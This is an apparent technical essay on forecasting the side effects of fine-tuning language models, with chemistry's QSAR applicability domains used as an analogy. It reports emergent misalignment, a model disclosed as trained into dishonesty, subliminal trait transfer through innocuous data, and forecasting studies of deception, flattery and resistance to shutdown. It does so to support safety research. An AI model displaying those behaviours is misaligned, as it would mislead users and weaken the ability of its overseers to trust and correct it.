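# When Predictions of What Fine-Tuning Will Teach a Model Stop Being Trustworthy

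## Fine-tuning side effects, and how chemists limit similar predictions

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, to make a model better at a specialty such as programming, or to change its manner. It can also have side effects, which are changes in behaviour unrelated to the data's subject. Developers usually find these only after training, and sometimes only after release.

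Researchers have begun to build predictors, which forecast how a fine-tuning job will change a model's behaviour before anyone runs it. A predictor that works on the cases its makers tried may still fail on a larger model, a different mix of data or a different training algorithm, and nothing in the forecast shows that it has failed. Chemists have faced a similar problem for decades. They predict a molecule's effects from its structure using statistical models called quantitative structure–activity relationships (QSAR), and they have developed ways to state where such a model is reliable.

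### What a fine-tuning run consists of

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn a text into probabilities for the next piece of text. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts how documents continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as adjusting the weights further, using dialogues between a user and an assistant, to bring the assistant's replies closer to what the developers want. The most common form of fine-tuning uses pairs of prompts and responses, and each training step makes the given responses a little more probable.

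Each training step starts from the loss, which is high when the model gives the desired response a low probability. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if only that weight moved slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), replaces the weights w with w − ηg, where g is the gradient and η is a small number. Adam adjusts each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the update so that a few directions do not dominate it. Two optimizers can therefore reach a similar loss on the same data but produce different weights.

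Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves each original matrix W fixed and trains only two thin matrices, whose product is added to W. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a LoRA of rank 32 trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Hidden states are the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer between the input text and the output probabilities. Researchers can record them without altering the model, so they are natural inputs for predictors.

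A run is one fine-tuning job, and three things fix it: the base model M, the dataset D and the training procedure T, which covers the optimizer, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. If M′ is the model that comes out, the outcome of the run for some behaviour B is the change in the measured rate of that behaviour:

Δ_B(M, D, T) = E_B(M′) − E_B(M)

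*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) measures the rate E_B by sampling a model's responses to a set of prompts, most of which do not mention the behaviour. A second language model scores each response 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it shows the behaviour, and the rate is the average score. Subtracting the base model's rate matters because a model may show some of the behaviour before any fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues credit a dataset with an effect only if the fine-tuned model's rate lies above the 95% confidence interval of the base model's rate. They leave the training recipe T out of their notation because they use a single recipe throughout, but a predictor meant for general use must include it.

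### Three side effects

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their collaborators fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security holes. After 6,000 such examples, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a model will praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. This broad harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset is called emergent misalignment. Data other than code can also cause it. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. Its first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting, whereas the original model had suggested freelance work and selling valuables. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues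 (2025) produced the effect with several other synthetic datasets, and with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

The size of the effect depends on more than the data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that after insecure-code training, roughly 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell after the same training in four model families, two from OpenAI and two from the Chinese Qwen series. The OpenAI models had full fine-tuning and the Qwen models had LoRA, so a difference between the two groups could come from either the base model or the training procedure.

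A model fine-tuned on outdated names for birds began to answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues mention that it said the United States has 38 states, which was true only between 1876 and 1889. Nothing in such data is harmful, so a filter for harmful content would let it through. Marks and colleagues explain both this case and the insecure code case by suggesting that training on a response makes the assistant more like someone who would give that response. People who use archaic bird names tend to belong to the nineteenth century, and people who slip vulnerabilities into a beginner's code tend to be malicious. This account fits the results well after the fact, but it is less precise for forecasting, because one has to guess which of the character's many traits will appear, and how often.

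The third case reached a commercial product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 discloses that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8. In a simulated retail business run by the testing company Andon Labs, the new model no longer showed the misconduct, but it earned less, fell for scammers more easily and negotiated worse. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, suspects that the removal also explains why the new model is less resistant to malicious instructions hidden in the material it works on.

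The episode provides limited evidence about any one dataset, because Anthropic's account gives no figure for the size of the effect, and two successive commercial models differ in many ways besides one block of training. The wording "training environments" also suggests reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts supply much of the data. Still, of the three cases, this one gives the strongest reason to want forecasts, because the developer was trying to improve a product rather than study misbehaviour.

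### Why not simply look at the data, or test afterwards?

Testing after training works only for behaviours that someone thought to test. Ye and colleagues point out that there are too many possible side effects to check them all, and nobody had an obvious reason to ask a model fine-tuned on bird names how many states there are.

People also predict the effects of fine-tuning poorly when they read the data in advance. Evans said in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that his group ran a small survey before revealing the insecure-code result, and respondents did not expect it. In a larger test, Ye and colleagues showed machine-learning researchers samples from fine-tuning datasets and asked which of eight behaviours each dataset would induce. In 63% of trials, the 21 participants who passed an attention check named a behaviour that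 the dataset did induce. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many of the datasets induce several of the eight. When only the behaviour each dataset was built to induce counts as correct, participants scored 21%, against 12.5% by chance.

A frontier language model did better on the same datasets, scoring 86% on the lenient count and 57% on the strict one. Much of the gap between the two comes from one frequent answer, resistance to being shut down, which happened to be right for two thirds of the datasets.

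Researchers have built dedicated predictors to improve on reading the data. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how well a fine-tuned model will perform, using statistics of the dataset and measurements from a short trial of the planned run. The evidence covers more than 1,300 runs, all on one base model, and concerns performance, not side effects. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) addresses side effects. On one task with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its method forecast a rate of 23.2% for a behaviour that reached 63.4% after fine-tuning. The forecast was in the right direction, while keyword and semantic screening of the data had found no risk. But a developer who could tolerate a rate of 30% would have gone ahead with the fine-tuning, relying on this forecast.

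### The chemists' version of the problem

A QSAR model has the general form

activity = f(descriptors) + error

where the activity is a measured effect, such as the concentration of a compound that kills half the fish in a tank, and the descriptors are numbers computed from the molecule's structure: its weight, its solubility in fat, the count of some group of atoms. The chemist fits f to compounds with known activity and applies it to compounds that nobody has tested. The method rests on the assumption that similar molecules have similar effects. That holds often enough to be useful, though chemists know many exceptions.

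The same technique predicts physical properties, and boiling points make an easy example. Alkanes are simple compounds of carbon and hydrogen. Among those with unbranched chains, pentane (five carbon atoms) boils at 36 °C, hexane (six) at 69, heptane (seven) at 98 and octane (eight) at 126. The best straight line through these four points is

boiling point in °C ≈ 29.9 × (number of carbon atoms) − 112

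The line passes within two degrees of all four boiling points. For nonane, which has nine carbons, it predicts 157 °C, and the true value is 151 °C. For methane, which has one carbon, it predicts −82 °C, but methane boils at about −162 °C. Neopentane has the same atoms as pentane in a compact, branched shape, so the line predicts the same boiling point for both. Neopentane boils at about 10 °C, some 28 degrees below the prediction. The equation gives no indication of which predictions are less reliable.

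Fine-tuning forecasts fit the same scheme if one treats a run as the counterpart of a molecule.

| In chemistry | In fine-tuning | An instance |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule | Run (base model, dataset, procedure) | GPT-4o, 6,000 insecure-code examples, one recipe |
| Structural descriptor | Run descriptor | Average response length; loss early in a probe run |
| Biological activity | Change in the rate of a behaviour | Rise in harmful answers to unrelated questions |
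| Laboratory assay | Test prompts and a judge | Eight open-ended questions, 30 answers to each |
| Compounds with known activity | Past runs with measured outcomes | The 1,300 runs behind TuneAhead |

This correspondence is an analogy, not a finding of either field. TuneAhead comes closest to it in practice, since Luo and colleagues represent each run as a list of descriptors and fit a statistical model to past runs. Only tests on language models can show whether the chemists' safeguards work equally well on them.

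### Where the correspondence is weak

Chemists can keep using old measurements because hexane bought today is the same substance as hexane bought in 1950. Base models, however, are soon replaced. Opus 4.8 appeared six weeks after Opus 4.7, and thezvi observes that the gaps between releases keep shrinking. Since the base model is part of every run, changing it means that all past runs are evidence about something slightly different. Some effects carry over from model to model, but a developer has to establish that for each new model.

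The archive is also small compared with public chemical databases, which hold measurements on millions of compounds. Ye and colleagues list five earlier studies that together reported 90 datasets with surprising side effects. Their own automated search added 6,575 more, but less variety than that number suggests, because the search optimised every dataset against one model of 1.7 billion weights, with LoRA, and each dataset holds only about 150 examples. They caution that theories that explain these datasets may not explain the side effects of real production data.

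A language model usually judges whether a response shows the behaviour, so a predictor fitted to its scores learns the judge's errors along with the behaviour. Judges also differ. When Ye and colleagues had a stronger judge re-score the stored responses from 9,119 candidate datasets, and required at least three responses that clearly showed the behaviour, 28% of the candidates dropped out. In one of its own evaluations of Opus 4.8, Anthropic used Opus 4.7 as the grader and warned that the scores may inherit that model's biases.

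Fine-tuning results also vary when the same run is repeated. Evans told 80,000 Hours that training the same model on the same data several times gives varying degrees of misalignment, and some of the datasets that Ye and colleagues collected did not produce their side effect again on retraining. Laboratory assays are noisy too, so chemistry differs from fine-tuning here only in degree. If two repetitions of a run differ by ten percentage points, any single forecast must miss at least one of them by at least five points, so some apparent prediction errors are really noise in the outcome.

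### Three reasons for a wrong forecast

Even without noise, a forecast can be wrong if the case lies outside the range in which the predictor has been tested. Methane, for example, lies outside the range of a line drawn through molecules with five to eight carbons, and a model ten times the size of the one Luo and colleagues used would lie outside TuneAhead's tested range. Chemists call the range in which a model's errors are known to be acceptable its applicability domain, and OECD guidance makes a clearly defined domain a condition for using a QSAR model in regulation.

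A forecast can also be wrong because nobody tested the predictor properly. The boiling-point line is off by less than two degrees on the four molecules used to fit it, but by 6 degrees on the next one in the series. A research group that tries ten predictors on twenty past runs and publishes the best score makes a subtler form of the same mistake, because it used those runs to choose the predictor. The remedy is external validation, which means testing the predictor on cases that were not used to build, tune or choose it.

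The outcome may also change abruptly between two cases that look almost alike, even when both are well inside the tested range. Neopentane is a mild example. Chemists call far steeper changes activity cliffs, and fine-tuning appears to have them too. Training on vulnerable code can make a model broadly misaligned, but most of that misalignment does not appear when the same code is presented as material for a security course.

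The 40-point miss on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could have any of these causes, and the two percentages alone are not enough to tell which. The cause matters because it determines which warning signs a developer can look for. A developer can often recognise an untested range before the run by comparing the run's descriptors with those of past runs, and can spot poor testing in the predictor's published record. An abrupt change gives neither sign, because the new run's descriptors are close to those of past runs that the predictor got right.

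## How the predictors work and what each assumes

Every predictor replaces the fine-tuning run with a procedure that takes less compute. Some perturb the base model and measure how its answers change, others compare the planned run with past runs, and others give the dataset to a language model and ask for a probability. Each method works only while some assumption about training holds, and these assumptions differ a good deal between methods.

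### Adding the data's average to the model

Manipulating Data Features (MDF), the method of *From Data to Behavior*, imitates training by pushing on the model's hidden states. The base model reads each of the n examples in the dataset, and MDF records the hidden state at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word that the model handles as a unit). It then takes the average, separately for each layer:

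h = (1/n) × (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

Next the base model receives a test question, such as what its favourite animal is. In every layer, MDF adds the average, multiplied by a number α, to the model's own hidden state a:

ã = a + αh

The forecast is the rate at which the altered model shows the behaviour. The method doesn't change any weights, so it takes little compute. On one dataset for the model Qwen3-14B, it took 449 seconds on a single GPU, compared with 2,519 seconds for fine-tuning.

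The researchers tested MDF mainly on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that does not mention the trait. To make such data, they instruct a model to love pandas and then have it do an unrelated task, such as continuing a list of numbers. Filters and human readers remove anything that hints at pandas. A second model fine-tuned on the remaining data still names the panda as its favourite animal more often than before. MDF assumes that the last hidden state carries traces of the trait even when no reader can find them in the data. Some direct evidence for this comes from data generated by a model that loved New York. The hidden states gave the words "New York City" a higher probability in this data than in ordinary data, and the gap widened as the model read further into each example.

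For Qwen3-14B the researchers report four cases. The figures are the percentage of responses that mention the target.

| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | MDF's forecast | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 | −4.2 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | +1.8 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 | −76.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 | +79.6 |

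The first two forecasts are good. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but misses nearly all of the effect, and the New York forecast has the wrong sign. MDF's average error over the four cases is 40.5 points, compared with 46.0 for always forecasting no change.

The Reagan miss follows from MDF's use of an average, which does not reflect how many examples went into it. With α = 2, MDF forecast 17.6% whether it used four examples or 256, whereas the actual fine-tuning used 8,747. The formula also leaves out the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, so α has to make up for all three, and the researchers pick it for each model and task from a range of 0 to 8. Raising α further does not help, because at α = 3 the model began to produce repetitive nonsense and the rate of Reagan answers fell. Disturbing the model this way therefore seems to break it long before the preference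 gets as strong as real training can make it.

The New York prediction failed for a different reason. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on ordinary control data, with no preference for the city, cut the rate at which it mentioned New York from 75.8% to 0.8%. After fine-tuning on the New York data, the rate was slightly higher, at 3.4%. MDF may therefore have been right that the data favoured New York, but it missed the much larger effect of fine-tuning on this kind of data at all. It forecast no change large enough to report for the control data either. One possible explanation for the drop is that the measurement also counts mentions in the reasoning Qwen3-14B writes before it answers. The training examples have very short answers, so the model may learn to reason less and have fewer occasions to mention the city. Nobody has tested this, and *From Data to Behavior* leaves the result as an unexplained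 anomaly.

The safety results are harder to interpret because the effects are small. The researchers measured how often Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts, requests worded to get past a model's refusals. The rate was 40.75% before fine-tuning and rose to between 41.85% and 47.85% after training on each of four datasets. MDF forecast a rise in all four cases, but its average error was 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for a forecast of no change.

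If the average h stands for the effect of the data, then subtracting it should make the model safer wherever adding it makes the model less safe. Results for a set of harmless instructions on safety topics cast doubt on this mechanism, because adding twice the average raised the unsafe rate to 47.25% and subtracting twice the average raised it to 48.0%. Here MDF may have measured how the model reacts to being pushed either way along that line. The sign did matter for instructions without safety topics, where adding the average gave an unsafe rate of 52.1% and subtracting it gave 40.35%, close to the starting rate.

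MDF thus assumes that training acts like the same push on every question, in the direction of the data's average. Its forecasts fail when training has an effect that the average does not contain, as with New York, or one too large for a push to reproduce, as with Reagan.

### Measuring the pull towards one trait

MDF injects the whole average, including everything the dataset shares with any other text, such as its language and format. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and collaborators introduced in July 2025, isolate a single trait by subtraction. To produce a vector for flattery, the model answers the same questions twice, once under instructions to flatter the user and once under instructions not to. Subtracting the average hidden state of the second set of answers from that of the first gives v, the direction in which the model's state moves when it flatters.

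The forecast for a dataset uses a quantity called the projection difference:

ΔP = (1/n) × Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v/‖v‖

Here xᵢ is a prompt from the dataset, yᵢ is the dataset's response, and yᵢ′ is the base model's own response to the same prompt. a(x, y) is the hidden state at one chosen layer, averaged over the tokens of the response. Multiplying by v/‖v‖ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the trait direction v.

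The model's own response yᵢ′ serves as a baseline. A dataset of history questions about massacres may score high on a vector for cruelty only because of its subject, but the base model's sober answers to the same questions will score high too, so subtracting their score removes the subject's effect. If a dataset's responses average 5 along the flattery vector and the model's own average 2, ΔP is 3, and training pulls the model towards flattery. If the dataset consists of the model's own responses, ΔP is 0.

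Runjin Chen's group found that datasets with a larger projection difference (ΔP) tended to produce a larger shift in the trait after fine-tuning. This correlation lets a developer rank candidate datasets, but predicting that flattery will rise from 10% to 35% also requires a line fitted to past runs to convert ΔP into a rate. The developer also has to name the trait in advance, so the method would miss a surprise like the one from the old bird names. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* avoids this problem by taking the vector from the difference between a model before and after training. That requires a finished run, so it can explain a side effect but not forecast it.

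The projection difference also assumes that the model represents the trait as a separate direction, and that this direction keeps its meaning as the weights change. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found problems with both assumptions in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They trained simple detectors for single formatting habits, such as bold type, and used them to remove the matching tokens from the training data. Other habits, such as emoji and tables, also declined, because the supposed bold detector had responded to decorated text in general. In another experiment, they steered a model along its refusal vector during training. Afterwards the vector had less influence on refusals, and recomputing it from the trained model restored only part of that influence. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't push on the vector this way, so the second result is only indirect evidence that the same problem could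 occur there.

### Comparing chosen and rejected responses

Bhalla and colleagues built a predictor for preference training. A preference dataset gives two responses to each prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. They studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. With hundreds of thousands of pairs, nobody can read them all and list every way the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones.

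The method starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as religious scripture or polite refusals. Because the dictionary often splits one concept into many narrow features, the method groups features that tend to be active together. For each pair of responses i and each group of features m, it then computes a score uᵢₘ, which is the share of the group's features that appear only in the chosen response minus the share that appear only in the rejected one.

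They then sort the pairs of responses by topic, without regard to which response was chosen, and compare each topic k with the rest of the dataset:

Δₖₘ = (average of uᵢₘ within topic k) − (average of uᵢₘ in all other topics)

The subtraction matters because chosen responses may be longer across the whole dataset and so contain more of every concept. A large positive Δ means that the data favours the concept within this topic in particular. The researchers keep a result only if it has the same sign in both halves of the data. A language model describes the groups, which gives a list of hypotheses about what the fine-tuned model will learn. A variant sorts by prompt instead, so it can distinguish data that rewards refusing dangerous requests from data that rewards refusing harmless ones.

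Bhalla and colleagues tested the forecasts using Llama-3.1-8B and Dolci, an open dataset from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). They sampled responses to Dolci prompts before and after DPO and compared the change in each group of features with the forecast. The forecasts explained 90% of the variation (R² = 0.9) with groups based on response topic and 58% with groups based on prompt. They expected the second figure to be lower because many of the prompt groups each make up only about 0.1% of the data and may have little effect on the model.

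An R² of 0.9 is high, but both sides of the comparison use the same features and prompts from the same dataset. The result shows that DPO teaches a model what the chosen responses contain. The comparison does not cover side effects such as emergent misalignment, which appear on prompts unrelated to the training data.

The individual behaviours give a better idea of the method's use. It found Dolci examples in which the chosen response complies with a harmful request and the rejected one refuses, and after DPO the model did refuse fewer harmful requests on separate benchmarks. By Ai2's account, researchers would have tested for that anyway. They would not have tested for a taste for stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, yet the method flagged a cluster of such prompts, and preference training made the model more willing to write them. Four narrower behaviours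 also increased after DPO, as forecast:

- flattering users who propose speculative physics
- writing questionable fan fiction
- recognising which benchmark a question comes from
- adding links, nearly all of them invented, to answers on sensitive topics

Bhalla and colleagues present these as their most interesting and egregious findings, and do not say how many other hypotheses they followed up without success. The flattery was also mostly limited to the contexts where it appeared in the training data. The model had already scored high on general tests of flattery before DPO, and its score barely changed afterward.

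The theory behind the method is a standard result about preference training. If π₀(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x before training, and r(x, y) is the reward, then the best model after training satisfies

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

where β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If the reward is a sum of separate contributions from independent concepts, each concept adds its own term to the logarithm of the probability, and one can read off the effects one at a time. The formatting experiment already shows that concepts are not always independent. The fan fiction shows it again. The researchers removed the offending examples from the preference data with a text search, and DPO still increased the behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the fine-tuning data from the stage before. Their explanation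 is that other preference examples amplified a habit the model already had. If so, a forecast from the preference data alone will miss whatever an earlier stage has left in the model.

The method can only find concepts that the model already has. Goodfire describes its results viewer as a search for a signal in the base model's representations before any preference training. The method was also tested on DPO, although Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* promises forecasts of what reinforcement learning will amplify or suppress. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, but in reinforcement learning proper the model produces much of the data during training, so there is no complete dataset to analyse beforehand.

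### Descriptors and a short trial run

Luo and colleagues fit TuneAhead to past runs, each described by 24 numbers, without using a theory of what training does to a model. Fourteen of the numbers describe the dataset, such as its size, its share of near-duplicates and the base model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text. The other ten come from a probe run, a 100-step trial of the planned run, and include the slope and variance of the loss, the size of the gradients and the distance the weights have moved. Luo and colleagues chose the 24 from more than 50 candidates by dropping those that were uninformative or redundant.

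The statistical model consists of boosted decision trees. A small tree sorts the past runs into groups using a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the loss varied by more than a certain amount, and assigns each group a number. A second tree learns to correct the errors of the first, a third corrects the remaining errors, and so on up to 140 trees. The forecast is the sum of their outputs.

When a case lies outside the past range, the boiling-point line keeps rising or falling, which is how it gave −82 °C for methane. A tree's output instead stays flat past its last dividing point. The datasets behind TuneAhead have between 500 and 25,000 examples. If a dataset had 250,000, the trees would treat its size as if it were 25,000, and the forecast would still look ordinary.

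The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Luo and colleagues held back 370 of their 1,300 or so runs for testing. The typical error on these (the root mean square error) was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of forecasts came within three points of the true score. They also tried cheaper or simpler methods on the same runs:

| Method | Typical error in points |
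|---|---|
| Extending the early loss curve in a straight line | 7.43 |
| Dataset descriptors only | 3.50 |
| Probe-run descriptors only | 3.38 |
| Slope of the early loss only | 3.33 |
| Scores of small stand-in models (ProxyLM) | 2.11 |
| All 24 descriptors | 1.47 |

The slope of the loss alone predicted as well as all ten probe descriptors together. The improvement comes from combining the probe run with facts about the data, since each catches failures the other misses. In one case, TuneAhead forecast a score of 21.2%, and the actual score was 20.2%. The descriptors pointed to an unstable loss and a large share of duplicates. Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, changed the optimizer's settings and cleaned the data, and the score rose to 48.7%. They made these changes together, so it is not clear which helped.

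The true scores in this test are averages over three repetitions of each run, so a developer who does a run only once will see more variation than 1.47 points suggests, even if the forecast is equally good. The 370 test runs also come from the same pool of modified public datasets as the runs used for fitting, so the figure may not carry over to new data. Luo and colleagues had to collect new runs and fit new predictors for two other base models, and those predictors had larger errors.

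TuneAhead forecasts performance, and Luo and colleagues warn against using it as a safety filter. In principle, one could fit the same trees to measured side effects, but the present descriptors may carry little information about them. The loss on insecure code can fall equally smoothly whether or not the model also becomes malicious elsewhere. Testing the partly trained model for the behaviour itself after the 100 steps would be more direct, but TuneAhead does not include such a test. TuneAhead also needs a probe run before it can make a prediction. The probe run takes just under eight minutes, compared with about three GPU-hours for a full run.

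All this assumes that the new run resembles the past ones, and that what happens in the first 100 steps is related to the final result in the same way as before.

### Asking a language model

A language model can also act as the predictor. The simplest way is to put a sample of the training data in its prompt, add a test question, and treat the answer as a forecast of what the fine-tuned model would say. This works poorly for the cases that matter most. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code can cause broad misalignment, but putting examples of that code in a prompt does not reliably do so. Examples in a prompt lead the model to continue their pattern on similar requests, while fine-tuning changes the weights used for every answer.

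Training can narrow this gap. Researchers fine-tune copies of a model on many small datasets, record how each copy answers questions on other topics, and then train the original model to give the same answers when shown only a few examples from that copy's dataset. If they start with 100 topics and set aside half for testing, the other 50 yield 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of a topic to fine-tune on and a topic to ask about, from only 50 fine-tuning runs. This has worked for cases that people can also guess, such as bad career advice leading to bad financial advice, but it is not yet known whether it works for surprising ones.

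*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of language models as forecasters. It contains more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a particular model on a particular dataset will increase a given kind of misbehaviour. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and resistance to shutdown. To find the answers, Chen, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the models and gave them multiple-choice questions in which exactly one option shows the misbehaviour. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the same model's drift after fine-tuning on harmless data. The second condition matters in cases like the New York example, where harmless data alone moved the rate by 75 points.

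The main score is the AUROC, the probability that the forecaster gives a higher number to a randomly chosen case in which the misbehaviour increased than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 426 test cases combine models and datasets that were not used in fitting.

| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, forecasting its own change | 0.448 |
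| Frontier models, given a sample of the data | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model, fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 |
| Frontier models, also given the results of weaker models on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Four separate signals, combined by a fitted formula | 0.801 |

In this test, the forecaster has to judge whether a particular change in a particular model will pass a threshold, which happens in about 22% of the test cases. Frontier models score low on it, although one of them scored 86% in Ye and colleagues' test, where it only had to name any one of the behaviours that a dataset induced.

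Fine-tuning the open model on past outcomes raised its score from 0.553 to 0.682. Training it on its own successful chains of reasoning gave a score of only 0.542. Selecting only the successful chains left too few cases in which misbehaviour had increased, so Chen and colleagues do not conclude that reasoning is useless.

Their best forecaster splits the task into parts. One signal is the base rate r, how often this kind of misbehaviour increased in past runs. For the next two, a language model samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on what is wrong with them. A second model reads the report and scores how coherently the data pushes towards each kind of misbehaviour. The score for the one in question is c, and the highest score for any kind is s. The last signal, b, is how often the base model already picks the bad option. With each signal rescaled so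 that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, the formula is

log(p/(1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96r − 0.50c + 2.40s − 0.19b

where p is the forecast probability. An average case gets 12%. If the dataset scores one standard deviation higher on both c and s, the forecast rises to 48%. If the misbehaviour is also one that often increases, with r = 1, it reaches 71%. The negative weight on c does not mean that a dataset aimed at deception makes deception less likely. The signals c and s are almost the same number in practice, and leaving out either one does no harm.

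The signal s comes from the character explanation of emergent misalignment. The results fit that explanation, since datasets with a higher s tended to induce more kinds of misbehaviour (correlation 0.79).

Chen and colleagues' forecaster ranks the test cases by risk with an AUROC of 0.801. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1), is 0.134, where lower is better. Always forecasting 25%, roughly the rate in the past runs, would score about 0.174 on these cases, so the forecaster improves on that by less than a quarter. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals in a prompt instead of a formula, ranked the cases nearly as well (AUROC 0.785), but its probabilities were less accurate than the constant forecast, with a Brier score of 0.206.

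Much of the forecaster's success comes from knowing which kinds of misbehaviour are common. Using only the base rate and the base model's own tendency, without reading the dataset, it reaches an AUROC of 0.736. That would be little use to a developer choosing between two datasets, because the base rate is the same for both, so the forecaster has to read the data to tell them apart. The target model has little effect on the forecast, since three of the four signals do not depend on it and the fourth, b, has a small weight. Chen and colleagues say that their forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with only a weak correction for the model.

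Any forecaster that reads the data assumes that the cause of the side effect is visible there. This holds for the 32 datasets in the benchmark, ten of which have some flaw in every response, such as financial predictions that express no doubt. The assumption fails for subliminal learning. *From Data to Behavior* gave GPT-4o an explanation of subliminal learning and asked it to look for signs of sympathy for Reagan, including a folksy tone and a fondness for low taxes. GPT-4o found nothing distinctive in the data, yet the model trained on it mentioned Reagan in 98.4% of its responses. MDF predicted at least the direction of the effect correctly, because it examines hidden states instead of words. But it needs access to those states, so unlike Chen and colleagues' method, it cannot run on commercial models such as GPT-4.1.

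### Fitted predictors and predictors derived from a theory

TuneAhead and Chen and colleagues' formula are predictors fitted to past runs, so the only reason to trust them on a new run is that it resembles the past ones. The applicability domain of TuneAhead's main version is therefore limited to one base model, LoRA, a few learning rates and batch sizes, and variants of public instruction datasets.

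MDF assumes that training moves a model along the data's average, the projection difference assumes that it moves the model along a trait, and Goodfire's method assumes that it moves the model towards whatever the chosen responses contain. None of them needs data from past runs, so a developer can apply them to a new model on the day it appears. Their forecasts are reliable only as long as training behaves as they assume.

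Chemistry has both kinds of predictor. A line through the boiling points of four alkanes is a fitted predictor, and you can only tell where it might fail by looking at which molecules it was fitted to. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, follows from the assumption that molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. A chemist can therefore tell without past measurements that it will fail for a gas close to condensing, where the attraction is significant.

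The assumptions of a fine-tuning theory are hard to check. Nothing about Qwen3-14B or the New York dataset looked unusual, and a list of past runs would not have helped, but a single run on ordinary data would have shown that fine-tuning by itself nearly wiped out the preference. A method that measures only the influence of the data therefore could not have predicted the result correctly. Gradient-based predictors have more explicit assumptions, for example that each training step is small enough for the gradient to describe its effect.

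In practice, most predictors combine a theory with values that have to be chosen or fitted. MDF comes from a theory, but someone has to choose α. Converting the projection difference into a rate requires a fitted line. Chen and colleagues' formula takes its strongest signal from a theory about bad characters and that signal's weight from past cases. Such a predictor can fail if the new run is unlike the old ones or if the theory does not hold for it, so a developer has to check for both.

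## The applicability domain: where a predictor has been shown to work

A fitted predictor gives a forecast for any run whose descriptors a developer can compute, just as the boiling-point line gives a temperature for methane. Chemists therefore publish a second rule with the model, for judging whether a molecule is similar enough to those used to build the model to trust the prediction. The rule is useful only if they can apply it before anyone measures the outcome.

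### What regulators ask of a model

Regulators use QSAR models for chemicals that nobody has tested, often to avoid animal testing. The regulator usually did not build the model, and the company submitting a prediction may gain from a favourable one. A model with a low average error may still be wrong about the chemical under review, because the average covers only the molecules its makers chose to test, and the chemical may be nothing like them. If the makers state the model's applicability domain, a reviewer can compute the chemical's descriptors and check whether it falls within that domain.

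In 2004 the member countries of the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) agreed on five principles for such models, which Luque Ruiz and Gómez-Nieto (2018) list in *Study of the Applicability Domain of the QSAR Classification Models*. The principles cover only chemicals, so the last column of the table extends them to fine-tuning by analogy.

| Principle | What it means in chemistry | Counterpart in fine-tuning |
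|---|---|---|
| Defined endpoint | The exact effect, and how the laboratory measures it | The behaviour, the test prompts and the judge |
| Unambiguous algorithm | Anyone can reproduce the prediction | No setting left to the user's judgement |
| Defined domain of applicability | Which molecules the model covers | Which runs the predictor covers |
| Measures of fit, robustness and predictive power | Errors on known and on new molecules | Errors on past and on new runs |
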